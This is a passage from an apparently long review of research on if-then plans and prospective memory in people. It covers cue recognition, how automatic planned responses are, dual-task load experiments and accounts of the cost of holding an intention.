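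Parks-Stamm and colleagues report, however, that planners in a 2004 experiment by Webb and Sheeran responded faster to the right cue and were no more likely to respond to similar but wrong ones. The two results may be compatible, because the tasks differed. A false alarm in Webb and Sheeran's task meant responding to something that resembled the cue, whereas Bieleke and colleagues made people choose between two keys under a confusing rule, where any shortcut would be tempting. In daily life, how often planners respond to the wrong situation probably depends on how hard it is to distinguish from the planned one and how much time they have.

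### Opportunities outside the plan

Attention is limited, so a plan that directs more of it to one situation may leave less for others that would serve the goal just as well. Parks-Stamm and colleagues played a fast story to 56 students, who had to type the first letter of every five-letter word they heard. All of them knew that the most common ones were "Laura" and "mouse", and half also made if-then plans for those two words. Planners caught an average of 21.4 of the 23 occurrences of those words, and the other students caught 19.7. But planners caught only 10.6 of the 22 other five-letter words, compared with 12.4 for the other students, so planners did no better overall.

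In their next experiment, students listened for words beginning with D and typed the number of letters in each. The hard part was counting the letters, since a D is easy to hear. Planners again did better with the two words they had planned for, "Danny" and "dragon", but this time they did no worse with the others. Parks-Stamm and colleagues conclude that a plan makes people miss alternatives only when these are hard to spot. A plan to buy vegetables when passing a certain stall makes sense for someone who walks by it every evening. If the stall accounts for only a tenth of their chances to buy vegetables, they may lose more by missing other chances than they gain from the plan.

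A stronger example comes from an experiment by Masicampo and Baumeister (2012), described in a 2021 review by Bieleke and colleagues. In it, 102 students had to visit a series of websites, answer questions about each, and along the way find the actor Bill Murray's year of birth on any site they liked. Some planned to look it up when they reached the film database IMDb. When IMDb came up, these students succeeded more often than those without a plan. But when IMDb never came up and the answer could be found only on Wikipedia, the students with a plan did worse than those without one.

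They may have noticed the opportunity. A student might have seen that Wikipedia would have the answer but left it for later, expecting IMDb to appear. That would be a reasonable decision that happened to turn out badly, whereas the students in the story experiment had no reason to skip a word. Either way, someone who has settled on one cue can fail to use another good opportunity.

### Categories and their examples

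Choosing a broader cue is one way to avoid missing opportunities. Epton and Armitage tried this in 2017 with 133 office workers who wanted to be more active. Some planned for up to ten specific obstacles, such as a closed gym, while others planned for a single general one, being tempted not to exercise. The general cue worked as well as the specific ones. According to the 2021 review, both groups reported more activity two months later, and a control group reported less.

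But a broad cue may become narrower in a person's mind. *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding* (Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) studied what people think about while forming an intention. In most of the eight experiments, the researchers told participants to press a key whenever a fruit word appeared during a later task, then immediately asked what was on their minds. (Participants received only this instruction and were not asked to make an if-then plan.) Many were thinking about unrelated things, such as exams, sleep or an ex-boyfriend. Across all the experiments, about a third said they had thought of specific examples, and "apple" was the most common fruit.

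The examples seem to come to mind without much effort. People who thought of examples and people who didn't both spent about 22 seconds reading the instructions. Chance also affected which examples people thought of. In one experiment with animal words, ten of the 68 students named "fish", which had appeared during practice, but none of the 60 students did in another experiment where it hadn't appeared. Examples evidently come to mind more readily for some categories than for others. About a third of people reported thinking of examples when the cue was "fruit", compared with only about one in eight in the same experiment when it was any word beginning with T.

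In the last experiment, students who had thought of specific fruits later remembered to press the key more reliably than students who had kept the general category in mind. Scullin and colleagues didn't assign people to think of examples, so the better performers may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits the idea that a specific picture of the cue makes it easier to recognise. It also suggests that someone who thinks of apples and bananas may be less prepared for "papaya" than for those words, although the instruction covers all three.

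### Cues that need a judgement

Most of the cues in these experiments are things that people can see or hear. Someone who reads the word "corn" has nothing left to decide, and even "papaya" is easy to classify once read. Everyday plans often depend on something less definite, such as "when it is safe to speak". No particular sight or sound marks that moment. A person has to judge it from who is in the room, how they have reacted so far and what would happen if the remark was badly received, and two sensible people could disagree. A strict definition of if-then plans, which requires a cue that the person can perceive, would probably exclude a plan with this cue.

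Gollwitzer's explanation also makes no clear prediction here. Planning can activate the representation of a word or a shape, but "safe to speak" has no single appearance. People might turn it into a few typical examples, such as the manager leaving the room, as Scullin's participants did with "fruit". They would then notice those moments quickly and overlook others that were just as safe. They might also speak up when the manager had gone but a loyal colleague was still listening.

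The nearest experiment to this case is by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997). Participants heard racist remarks from someone secretly working with the researchers, and their goal was to argue back. Those who had made plans specifying good opportunities for a counterargument spoke up more promptly when the opportunities came. Choosing a good moment to interrupt takes judgement, but the planners had done at least part of the judging when they specified the opportunities in advance. The experiment shows that people can act promptly at a moment they have already judged suitable, which is easier than recognising such a moment from scratch.

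Other experiments have used cues more abstract than a word. In one by Gilbert and colleagues (2009), included in the 2021 review, 16 students had to press a middle button in rare cases where, for example, the same letter appeared on both sides of a screen, once as a capital and once in lower case. They pressed it in 76 per cent of these cases with an if-then plan and 65 per cent with only a goal. The cue was a relation between two letters, so a plan doesn't have to name one fixed object, but anyone could still check at a glance whether the cue was present.

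Wolff and colleagues (2018) used a more subjective cue. They asked 60 women to hold two interlocked rings for as long as possible without letting them touch. Some planned to ignore the strain and urge themselves on if the task became "too strenuous for me", which left each woman to decide when that was. They held out no longer than women without the plan. The plan may have failed because of its response, even if the women noticed the cue, since trying to ignore discomfort can make people more aware of it.

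None of these experiments tested whether planning helps people judge an uncertain situation correctly. To find out, researchers could show planners and non-planners the same ambiguous conversations and record how soon each group recognised a safe moment to speak and how often it mistook an unsafe moment for a safe one. Planners might recognise safe moments sooner but also make more of these mistakes.

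## How automatic the planned response is

Gollwitzer argues that a patient's plan to take a pill after breakfast helps them notice that breakfast has ended and also triggers the reach for the pill box. In *Implementation Intentions*, he compares someone who meets a planned cue with a driver who sets off when the light turns green, without first deciding to press the accelerator. Drivers acquire this response over many journeys, whereas strategic automaticity would give a planner a similar response after one decision.

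A response can be automatic in several ways, which don't always occur together. Gollwitzer claims that planned responses are automatic in three of these ways. They are immediate, so the person starts to act quickly once the cue appears. They are efficient, taking so little mental capacity that a second task shouldn't interfere with them. And they need no conscious intent when the cue appears, because the person made the decision earlier. Speed alone is weak evidence that a response is automatic, since a chess player with ten seconds left on the clock moves at once, but deliberately and with full concentration.

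### Speed

Gollwitzer and Brandstätter first tested the immediacy of planned responses in the experiment where planners argued back more promptly against racist remarks. As Wieber and colleagues describe it, all the participants first marked the scenes in a video where a counterargument would fit, so choosing the moments in advance can't explain why the planners were faster. But the participants had nothing else to do while they waited, and people who are only waiting can also make a deliberate decision quickly.

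Later experiments measured speed in milliseconds. In *Implementation Intentions and Efficient Action Initiation*, Brandstatter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) used a task in which participants pressed a button when a number appeared on a screen but not when a letter did. To prepare for one number, participants either told themselves that they would respond especially fast to it or copied it repeatedly, which made it familiar without a plan. The researchers measured how much faster participants responded to that number than to the others.

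In one of these experiments, 20 patients in an acute schizophrenic episode and 20 healthy people prepared in both ways, one after the other. The patients responded to the special number 49 milliseconds faster after planning and 24 milliseconds faster after copying. The healthy participants responded 36 milliseconds faster after planning and 25 after copying. Planning therefore made people faster than familiarity alone did, but only by a few hundredths of a second. They were also already making this response to every number.

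It is also unclear which step the plan speeds up. Someone may press sooner because they recognise the number sooner, which would fit the evidence on cues, or because recognising it triggers the movement faster, as strategic automaticity requires.

An experiment by Janczyk and colleagues (2015) tested whether planners respond faster because they recognise the cue sooner or because they choose the response more quickly. It relied on the finding that people can take in two signals at once but can choose a response to only one at a time. If the second signal closely follows the first, choosing its response has to wait. Choosing more quickly would still speed up that response, but recognising the signal sooner would not. Planners were faster only when the gap between the signals was longer, which suggests that, in that task at least, they saved time by recognising the cue sooner.

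### A second task

Brandstatter and colleagues then added a second task. They asked 68 male students to work on nonsense syllables such as "nax" while numbers and letters appeared beside them, just outside the centre of their gaze. In the easy version, the students said whatever a syllable brought to mind. In the hard version, they repeated the syllables aloud and memorised them. Planners responded 34 milliseconds faster to their special number than to the others, while students who had only copied it out responded 5 milliseconds faster. The planners' advantage did not differ reliably between the easy and hard versions.

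The hard version may not have been hard enough. On a scale from 0 to 9, students rated its difficulty at 5.3 and that of the easy version at 4.7, a difference that was not quite significant. Students also planned by telling themselves, "I definitely want to respond to number 5 as quickly as possible," which sounds more like a goal intention than an if-then plan, so some of the benefit may have come from extra determination.

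In the next experiment, the easy and hard tasks differed more clearly in difficulty. Thirty-three students used a mouse to keep a square around a circle that wandered across the screen, and they clicked whenever a number appeared inside the circle. When the experimenters made the square smaller, the overlap fell from 97 to 82 per cent. Students again sped up more for the special number after planning (83 milliseconds) than after copying (62 milliseconds). With a plan, the gain was 90 milliseconds during easy tracking and 80 during hard tracking, a difference that chance could explain. Planning did not make their tracking worse.

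The experiment supports efficiency only in the weaker sense that planning still helps when people are busy. It does not support the stronger sense, that being busy has no effect on the planned response. Students became slower during hard tracking, even at the number they had planned for. They kept most of their lead on that number because they had been faster to begin with.

### Patients and people under stress

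Some people's circumstances make it hard for them to control their actions. If planned responses need little control, these people should still benefit from a plan, perhaps more than others do.

Brandstatter and colleagues reasoned this way about the opiate patients who had to write a curriculum vitae by five o'clock. The success rates given earlier, 80 per cent with a relevant plan and none without, came from patients still in withdrawal, who the researchers assumed were preoccupied with craving. Among patients whose symptoms had passed, 4 of the 10 with a relevant plan handed in a curriculum vitae, and none of the 10 without one did. Craving evidently didn't stop plans from working. But the experimenters did not measure how distracted anyone was, and the hospital filled the recovered patients' day with therapy while the others rested, so the patients in withdrawal may have had more time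 to write.

More direct evidence comes from people with damage to the frontal lobes, which are important for the deliberate control of action. Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) gave the number task, along with a second task, to patients with this damage, patients with other brain injuries and healthy students. Wieber and colleagues report that all three groups responded faster to a number they had planned for. Patients who did badly on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires thinking several moves ahead, benefited most. This fits the idea that planned responses bypass deliberate control, though people who start out slow also have more room to improve.

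Research on older adults is less consistent. Wieber and colleagues describe one study in which people with strong and weak frontal-lobe function benefited equally from planning. In two others, plans to measure blood pressure helped people most if they scored poorly on tests of reasoning speed or task switching. Wieber and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

Stress can temporarily impair control in healthy people. In another experiment that Wieber and colleagues review, participants prepared for a button-pressing task and then had to improvise a speech in front of a camera. Their heart rates and levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose equally whether or not they had made a plan. Afterwards, those with only a goal did worse at the task than people who had rested, but those with a plan did not.

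Acting on a plan can still take effort. Bieleke and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Freydefont and colleagues with a tracking task much like the one above. Freydefont's team estimated effort from how long the heart takes to start pumping out blood on each beat, since this interval shortens when people try harder. In the difficult version, planners did as well as everyone else with less effort. In the very difficult version, they put in more effort than the others, who seem to have partly given up. The groups had only 8 to 15 people each, but the result suggests that planning made the task seem more manageable rather than making the response effortless.

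### Acting without a decision at the time

Researchers have tested whether a planned response needs conscious intent by showing people the cue too briefly for them to see it consciously. If the response begins anyway, the person can't have consciously decided to make it when the cue appeared.

Gollwitzer describes an early experiment by Malzacher (1992). An experimenter insulted the participants, who all formed the goal of complaining to her. Some also planned to tell her how unfriendly she was as soon as they saw her again. In what seemed to be a separate study, they then read adjectives from a screen as fast as they could. Just before each adjective, either her face or a neutral one appeared for less than a hundredth of a second. After her face, participants who had made the plan were much slower to read positive adjectives and tended to read negative ones faster. Those with only the goal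 did not show this pattern.

Reading "rude" quickly is very different from calling someone rude. Webb and Sheeran's experiment with the made-up word "avenda" had a similar limitation, because it measured how quickly people recognised a word rather than the planned key press itself. When "avenda" flashed up for 17 milliseconds, planners were quicker to recognise the word "press", which named their planned response.

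In Bayer and colleagues' (2009) first experiment, hidden cues made planners faster at reading aloud words related to the planned response. In the second, the cues made them faster at starting the response itself. Wieber and colleagues take this as evidence that the cue triggers the response without a further conscious decision.

The experiments suggest that a cue can start preparing a planned response before the person knows they have seen the cue, which is a sign of automaticity. But speeding up a response that someone is about to make is different from making them act when they are occupied with something else. A patient who is reading the newspaper has to stop before reaching for the pill box, and the several movements that follow leave plenty of time to notice and think about what they are doing.

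### What brain imaging adds

If planned actions rely on the cue rather than on deliberate control, they might involve different brain activity. To test this, Gilbert, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Separable Brain Systems Supporting Cued Versus Self-Initiated Realization of Delayed Intentions*, scanned the 16 people in the experiment with matching letters, who also did a similar task with dots. For one task, participants silently read a plan that ended "I will press the middle button". For the other, they read a sentence that ended "I can score 5 points". They knew about the button in both tasks, but only the plan mentioned it.

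The researchers focused mainly on the area at the very front of the brain. Earlier studies had linked its outer part to attending to one's own thoughts and its inner part to attending to the outside world. As predicted, the outer part was more active when participants responded with the points instruction, and the inner part was more active when they responded with the plan. Activity in a wider network of frontal and parietal regions was also higher throughout the task with the points instruction. No region showed more sustained activity with the plan, although participants caught more of the cues with it.

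The evidence is better for the outer part than for the inner part. Gilbert and colleagues checked three outer locations that an earlier study had identified, and all three showed the expected difference. At the corresponding inner location, the difference just missed significance (p = 0.07). Their search of the whole brain did find a tiny inner region, but they had not corrected for the large number of places they searched. Participants also sorted letters and dots more slowly once they had an intention to remember, and their speed did not differ significantly between the two instructions. So the plan made the response more reliable, but it did not clearly reduce the effort of holding the intention.

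According to Bieleke and colleagues, later studies have replicated the finding, but those studies test the same general idea with quite different tasks. One is the 2018 experiment with the interlocked rings, in which planners had less activity in the outer prefrontal cortex, a region associated with effortful control, even though they did not hold out longer than controls. When Bieleke and Wolff (2017) gave 62 other women the same task and the same plan, planners reported more exertion at the end than controls did (9.4 against 8.2 on a scale that ran to about 10). If brain activity also fell in that experiment, the drop did not make the task feel easier.

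Recordings of the brain's electrical activity are more informative about timing. Wieber and colleagues describe a study of people with a fear of spiders, some of whom planned to ignore any spider they saw. Those who planned this had a smaller visual response to pictures of spiders about 120 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, which is probably too soon for deliberate control. The goal of not being frightened did not have this effect on its own. The plan seems to have worked very quickly, but ignoring something doesn't require people to interrupt what they are doing.

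### A more demanding test

The main challenge to strategic automaticity came in 2010 from Mark McDaniel and Michael Scullin, memory researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. They reasoned that if the cue sets off the response by itself, planners should respond just as often when they are very busy. They suspected that people in earlier experiments had not been busy enough for a proper test.

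In their first experiment, 64 students saw pairs of words, such as "corn" and "vegetable", and decided as fast as possible whether one belonged to the category named by the other. They also had to remember to press the Z key if they saw either of two particular words. Half made an if-then plan, said it aloud three times, and then spent 30 seconds picturing themselves seeing the words and pressing the key. The others said that they wanted to press Z for those words and pictured themselves judging categories. During half the trials, everyone also called out a random digit every second in time with a metronome. This heavy load roughly doubled the time planners took over each category judgement.

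The table gives the share of cues to which students in each of the three experiments responded.

| Experiment and preparation | Judging categories only | Also calling out digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1: if-then plan | 72% | 34% |
| 1: ordinary instruction | 56% | 30% |
| 2: if-then plan and filling in blanks | 52% | 25% |
| 2: filling in blanks only | 63% | 33% |
| 2: ordinary instruction | 31% | 21% |
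| 3: if-then plan | 58% | 17% |
| 3: ten practice trials | 54% | 35% |

In the first experiment, planners did better than students without a plan under normal conditions. When they were calling out digits, planners missed about two thirds of the cues and no longer did significantly better than the others.

A reviewer objected that a plan with two alternative words might create a weak link, so the second experiment, with 72 students, used only the word "history". It also tested whether the if-then form matters. One group filled in the missing parts of the instruction from memory, first the response when given the cue, then the cue when given the response. The planners did this too, but had also said the full if-then sentence aloud. Under normal conditions, both groups did better than students given the ordinary instruction, and the planners did no better than the group that only filled in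 the blanks. Saying the if-then sentence seems to add little once people have practised connecting the cue and the response.

The third experiment tested Gollwitzer's description of plans as "instant habits" by comparing planning with actual repetition. Of 48 students, half made a plan. The others met their cue words ten times during practice and were told to get into the habit of pressing the key. Under normal conditions, the two groups did about equally well. When they also had to call out digits, the practised students responded twice as often as the planners. Even this small amount of practice therefore protected the response better than a plan did, but the practised students still missed most of the cues, so ten trials had not created a robust habit.

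Planners responded much less often under load in all three experiments, which is strong evidence that whether the cue sets off the response depends on what else they are doing. The evidence that load removed the benefit of planning is weaker. In the first experiment, the planners' advantage shrank from 16 percentage points to 4, but each student met only two cues in each condition, and students varied enough that chance could have produced a change of that size. Planning may still help under heavy load, but too little for these experiments to detect.

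### Remembering the plan and carrying it out

McDaniel and Scullin explain the results by distinguishing between retrieving an intention and executing it. In their view, planning strengthens the association between the cue and the intended action, so "corn" is more likely to bring the Z key to mind. The student still has to press the key, though. They may be about to answer a category question and call out the next digit, so they have to remember the intention until they are free to act on it. They can forget it in the meantime, as some people did within five seconds in the experiment by Einstein and colleagues.

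On Gollwitzer's account, there should be no such gap, so the student would have nothing to schedule or hold in mind.

One incidental result fits the idea of a reminder. Between learning the instruction and starting the main task, students in the first and third experiments did another task, deciding whether strings of letters were words. The experimenters told them not to press the Z key during this task, but their cue words still appeared in it. Planners took 502 milliseconds to identify their own cue words and 482 for comparable words. Something about the intention seems to have come to mind and slowed them slightly. Students with the ordinary instruction showed a similar delay, so the effect didn't depend on having a plan.

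Calling out digits may also have kept students from taking in the cue properly, in which case the response could still be automatic once the cue had registered. Even under load, students got nearly nine in ten category judgements right, so they must have read most of the words. But reading a word well enough to classify it may not be enough to recognise it as one's cue. McDaniel and Scullin accept that load could disrupt retrieval as well as execution, and their experiments can't show how many failures came from each.

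### When planning does protect the response

Two years earlier, McDaniel had found a different result with Howard and Butler. In their experiment, people rated qualities of words and had to remember to respond to certain cues, sometimes while generating random digits. They missed more cues while generating digits if they had ordinary instructions, but not if they had an if-then plan.

McDaniel and Scullin attribute the difference to how much time people had. In the 2008 experiment, each word stayed on the screen for five seconds, leaving time to think about the intention. The ratings were also matters of opinion, so people could give them less thought without making mistakes. All the groups in that experiment responded to at least 82 per cent of the cues, which suggests that the load was light. In 2010, the judgements had right and wrong answers, and students had to make them quickly. The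 explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing experiments that differed in several ways. To test it properly, researchers would have to vary the pace within one experiment and keep everything else the same.

A year later, another laboratory found that planning helped people remember an intention while doing a second task. Brewer, Ball and colleagues (2011), in *Divided attention interferes with fulfilling activity-based intentions*, asked students to say "now" when they had finished a long series of decisions about whether letter strings were words. In the second experiment, half of the 180 students wrote out an if-then plan three times, and half of each group also had to produce a random number every second and a half. The random-number task reduced the share who remembered from 82 to 53 per cent among students without a plan, but only from 98 to 91 per cent among those with one.

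The planners were no slower or less accurate at the word decisions, which suggests that they weren't sacrificing that task in order to remember. Brewer and colleagues still leave open whether the response was automatic. They point out that the intention applied only at the end of the task, so students had no reason to shift attention to it beforehand.

This result is consistent with the retrieval and execution account. When Brewer's students had to say "now", the word decisions were over and a screen showed "Thanks and Goodbye". They still had to produce numbers, but they had ten seconds to respond. The students in St. Louis had to press the key during the category judgement itself or on the next one. If planning mainly gives people a better reminder, it should help most when they have time to act on it, as Brewer's students did. However, the two experiments also differed in their cues and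 instructions, and each of Brewer's students had only one chance to respond.

Wieber and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 36 prospective memory studies, in which planning improved performance by 0.45 standard deviations on average. They now accept that a plan may start a response automatically but that carrying it out may still need deliberate control. This claim is weaker than the earlier comparison with the driver at the green light, and the load experiments justify the change. Planning reliably makes people respond faster to a cue, even during a moderately demanding second task, but distraction can still interfere with the planned response. The subliminal experiments support only the claim that the first stage of a response, such as preparing to press a key, happens without a fresh decision.

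### Responses that become costly

Legrand and colleagues (2017) tested whether people keep making a planned response even when it starts to hurt them, as they would if it were as fixed as a reflex. Bieleke and colleagues summarise the three experiments, which involved a total of 240 students. The students had to pick a card of a matching colour as fast as possible. One matching card always appeared before the others, so picking it was the quickest way to succeed, but it also had an unpleasant consequence. Some students had a goal of picking a correct card quickly, and others had an if-then plan to press the key for a matching card.

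When the consequence was a burst of noise, students with only the goal picked the early card less often as the experiment went on, falling from 74 per cent of the time in the first quarter to 60 per cent in the last. Planners hardly changed, going from 72 to 70 per cent. The pattern was similar when the consequence was having to press the space bar repeatedly. But when picking the early card cost them money, planners fell from 72 to 31 per cent, and the other students from 60 to 39.

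Planned responses therefore persisted despite a minor annoyance that put other people off, but stopped when the consequences were bad enough. A reflex would not depend on its consequences in this way. However, the students had many trials to learn the drawbacks of the early card, so the experiments show that people can stop following a plan over time, but not that they can hold back a planned response the first time it would be a mistake.

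## How an intention is held until its cue appears

A patient who decides at bedtime to take a pill after breakfast has to keep that intention through a night's sleep and an hour of the morning. This might take some effort the whole time, or none until breakfast is over. Memory researchers look for that effort by measuring how fast people do another task while they hold an intention.

### The cost of holding an intention

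In the usual experiment, people do an ongoing task with an intention to remember and also without one. The monitoring cost is the difference in their speed:

monitoring cost = mean response time with an intention − mean response time without one

The monitoring cost of an intention is how much it slows people down on another task while they wait for the cue. Suppose people take 700 milliseconds on average to decide whether a string of letters is a word, and 750 when they also have to remember to press a special key for certain words. The monitoring cost is then 50 milliseconds. Researchers calculate it only from trials without the cue, because people who meet the cue have an extra reason to slow down. The name assumes that monitoring causes the slowing, which some researchers dispute.

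How much an intention interferes with the ongoing task depends heavily on the cue. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the task of telling words from non-words. A cue is focal if the ongoing task already makes the person process the features that identify it. The word "rake" is a focal cue here because a person has to read it as a word to decide that it is one. "Any word beginning with r" is a nonfocal cue because the task doesn't direct attention to first letters. The same cue would be focal if the task were to put words in alphabetical order.

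In 2005, Einstein and colleagues compared a focal cue, a particular word, with a nonfocal one, the syllable "tor". People caught more of the focal cues and slowed down less. Other laboratories have found the same pattern. In *Boundary Conditions on Delayed Responding Theories of PM*, Ball et al. (2020) describe the slowdown from a focal intention as typically negligible.

Outside the laboratory, someone who plans to give a friend a message when they meet has a focal cue, because talking to the friend involves recognising her. A driver who plans to buy stamps when passing a post office probably has a nonfocal cue, because the driver is watching the traffic.

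### Whether waiting always takes attention

Rebekah Smith (2003), in *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory*, studied the slowing directly. She gave people six words to remember and asked them to press a key if any of the six appeared while they were telling words from non-words. They became substantially slower at the ongoing task, and those who slowed down most also remembered the key most often. Smith proposed that people have to devote some of their limited attention to being ready for the cue, perhaps without knowing it. If so, remembering to act always takes some attention away from the ongoing task.

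Smith and her colleagues later said that people don't have to prepare constantly from the moment they form an intention, as Cohen et al. (2008) point out in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember*. The patient could sleep and shower without giving the pill any attention, as long as they started preparing around breakfast. But something has to make them start. If breakfast brings the pill to mind when they weren't preparing for it, they have remembered it without preparatory attention.

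In 2000, McDaniel and Einstein proposed the multiprocess framework, in which people can remember an intention either by monitoring for its cue or by spontaneous retrieval, where meeting the cue brings the intention to mind without monitoring. Someone who intends to press a key when they see the word "rake" stores an association between the word and the key, and reading "rake" later can make the intention "pop" into mind. McDaniel and Einstein expect spontaneous retrieval to work well for focal cues, which people can recognise from features they already process for the ongoing task. With nonfocal cues, people usually have to monitor because the task doesn't make them process the features they need.

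To test this, researchers need people who have an intention but aren't monitoring for the cue. This is hard to arrange in a laboratory because people who have just heard about a cue expect to see it soon. In one experiment that McDaniel and colleagues describe, Scullin and others stressed the importance of the ongoing task and showed the cue only once, after more than 500 decisions about words. By then, people with a focal cue had stopped slowing down, yet most still responded to it. Very few people responded to a nonfocal cue, and success depended on whether they were monitoring around the time it appeared.

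Einstein and colleagues used a different method in Experiment 5 of their 2005 paper. Participants formed an intention to respond to certain words in one task. The researchers then had them set the intention aside and do another task, in which they had to tell words from non-words as fast as possible. The cue words appeared in this task too. Participants had no reason to look for them, but took longer to judge them than comparable words. Other experiments, including McDaniel and Scullin's with the Z key, have repeatedly found the same delay.

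Such a delay might mean that the intention came fully back to mind, or only that the word seemed vaguely special. To find out, McDaniel, Einstein and others stopped people at various points while the intention was suspended and asked what they were thinking about. Before the first cue, none of the 82 participants was thinking about the intention. Just after it, about 40 per cent were, so the cue often brought the whole intention back. The absence of such thoughts before the cue is good evidence against constant rehearsal, but a single question covers only one moment. Even if 3 per cent of people were thinking about the intention at any given time, there would be about a one in twelve chance that a sample of 82 included none of them.

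Spontaneous retrieval can also require some attention. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes two experiments in which Harrison and colleagues encouraged people to rely on it. A moderately demanding second task did not impair their performance, but generating random numbers made them miss cues. So even if people need no attention while they wait for a cue, they may need some when it arrives.

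A meta-analysis cited in *Prospective memory assessment* fits the multiprocess framework less well. It found that people with more focal cues to remember caught fewer of them, without slowing down much. If each cue brings back the intention by itself, the number of cues shouldn't matter. Perhaps people form weaker associations when they have more words to learn.

### Caution as an alternative explanation

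Smith and the multiprocess theorists disagreed about when people monitor, but both assumed that people slow down because monitoring takes attention from the ongoing task. Heathcote, Loft and Remington (2015) challenged that assumption in *Slow down and remember to remember!* According to their delay theory, people with an intention respond more cautiously in the ongoing task, which gives the intended response time to come before the ongoing task's response.

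The theory treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. While someone looks at a string of letters, evidence that it is a word accumulates at some rate, and they respond when it reaches a threshold. In a simplified version,

response time = threshold ÷ rate + 0.2 seconds,

where the 0.2 seconds covers seeing the letters and moving a finger. With a rate of 2 per second and a threshold of 1.0, the response takes 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 seconds. If the person becomes more careful and raises the threshold to 1.1, it takes 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.75 seconds. The monitoring cost is 50 milliseconds, although the person processes each string as fast as before and has taken no attention away from it.

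Sharing attention would lower the rate instead. A fall from 2 to about 1.82 per second, with the threshold still at 1.0, also adds 50 milliseconds, so researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from average speed alone. They fit fuller models to people's mistakes and to the whole spread of their response times. Both greater caution and poorer processing slow people down, but caution generally makes them more accurate, while poorer processing makes them less accurate.

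Heathcote and colleagues applied such models to two new sets of data and two earlier ones that other researchers had taken as evidence of shared attention. Having an intention had little effect on rates but consistently raised thresholds. They also reanalysed an experiment by Lourenço and colleagues and found that people had been especially cautious about the kind of item that might contain a cue. If every cue is a word, for example, it makes sense to hesitate before answering "word" but not before answering "non-word".

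Evidence for this selective caution is mixed. Strickland, Loft and Heathcote (2021), in *Evidence Accumulation Modeling of Event-Based Prospective Memory*, describe an experiment by Horn and Bayen in which people became more cautious about both answers even though all the cues were words. Horn and Bayen concluded that people were responding to the task being more complicated, not slowing down to allow time for the intention. In Strickland's own work, some participants seemed to learn over many trials which answer was worth delaying.

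*Investigating the effects of ongoing task bias on prospective memory* points out a larger gap in the 2015 models. They covered only the ongoing task, so they couldn't show that caution helps anyone remember. Strickland and others later added the intended response as a competitor, with its own rate and threshold. The person makes whichever response reaches its threshold first.

Suppose a cue appears and evidence for pressing the special key accumulates at 1.5 per second towards a threshold of 0.8, which it reaches after 533 milliseconds. The word decision takes only 500 milliseconds, so the person answers "word" and misses the cue. The table shows three changes, any one of which would lead the person to press the special key instead. The numbers are invented, and the times leave out the constant 0.2 seconds.

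| Change | Word decision | Special key | Which comes first | Cost on cue-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 ms | 533 ms | Word decision | None |
| More caution about the word decision (threshold 1.1) | 550 ms | 533 ms | Special key | 50 ms |
| More readiness to press the special key (threshold 0.7) | 500 ms | 467 ms | Special key | None |
| The cue itself slows the word decision (rate 1.8) | 556 ms | 533 ms | Special key | None |

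Strickland and colleagues report evidence for all three changes from two experiments with almost 4,000 trials per person. Caution about the ongoing task explained why monitoring slows that task, but it mattered less for catching cues than the other two changes. People whose ongoing decisions slowed most when a cue appeared tended to catch the most cues. This slowing was also stronger for focal cues. Because it happens only when a cue appears, it helps to explain why people can catch focal cues with so little slowing on other trials.

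*Proceeding with care for successful prospective memory*, by Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel, also casts doubt on how much caution helps. It compared caution with active monitoring. As Strickland and colleagues describe the experiment, some participants were told to be careful and not to look for cues. They became more cautious but caught no more cues than people with ordinary instructions, and fewer than people told to check on every trial. Strickland and colleagues reply that telling people not to look may have cancelled out the benefit of caution.

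*Retrieval in prospective memory* (2019) paired an intention that people could recognise quickly with an ongoing task that took longer. Delay theory implies that people should then have had enough time to recognise even a nonfocal cue before responding to the ongoing task. They still caught more focal cues than nonfocal ones, although they delayed their responses less for focal cues. However, Loft and Remington (2013) found that making people wait briefly before responding reduced the advantage of focal cues. Extra time probably helps, but it doesn't seem to account for the whole difference.

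Even if delay theory is right about the slowing, waiting may still take effort. Strickland and colleagues point out that the models show only that monitoring took no attention from the ongoing task. People may have had attention to spare, since telling words from non-words isn't very demanding. In simulations of air traffic control and maritime surveillance, where people are much busier, the same researchers found signs that monitoring took attention from the ongoing task.

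### How expectation changes monitoring

In daily life, the same person probably monitors for a cue at some times and not at others, although the laboratory comparisons make it look as if people either monitor or don't, depending on the cue. Someone who plans to buy milk on the way home may forget about it at work, then start looking out for a shop after seeing a supermarket advertisement on the bus.

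Scullin, McDaniel and Shelton (2013), in *The Dynamic Multiprocess Framework*, studied these changes over a longer wait. They told participants that cues might appear in any of several tasks, which began either 20 minutes or 12 hours later. Participants showed no slowing from monitoring before the first cue. Those who remembered to respond to it then slowed down, apparently because they now expected more cues. Scullin and colleagues conclude that people monitor when they expect a cue and otherwise rely on spontaneous retrieval.

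The people who slowed down were those who had caught the first cue. The researchers couldn't assign anyone to catch it, so the people who did may have been more conscientious to begin with. But that wouldn't explain why they hadn't been slower earlier.

*Prior experience with target encounter affects attention allocation and prospective memory performance* describes a similar pattern over repeated tasks. Participants who saw no cue in the first three blocks responded faster with each block, then slowed down in the fourth, where cues appeared. Practice alone could explain why they sped up, but not why they slowed down after the first cue.

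Telling people when to expect a cue has a similar effect. In *Looking for cues over time*, participants did better when they knew that a cue was 90 per cent likely to appear soon. With nonfocal cues, monitoring also interfered more with their ongoing task. But the effect of this information didn't clearly depend on whether the cue was focal, so the researchers describe their support for the dynamic framework as incomplete.

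What people do when they start monitoring is less clear. According to Valdez and Bugg (2026, *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*), the most influential answer comes from a 2003 paper by Guynn, who proposed that people enter a general state of readiness to treat events as reminders, and that they also check for the particular cue. The milk buyer would have the errand in mind for the whole walk home but look for a shop only now and then. Valdez and Bugg point out that nobody had replicated Guynn's findings before their own attempt.

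### What an if-then plan does to the cost

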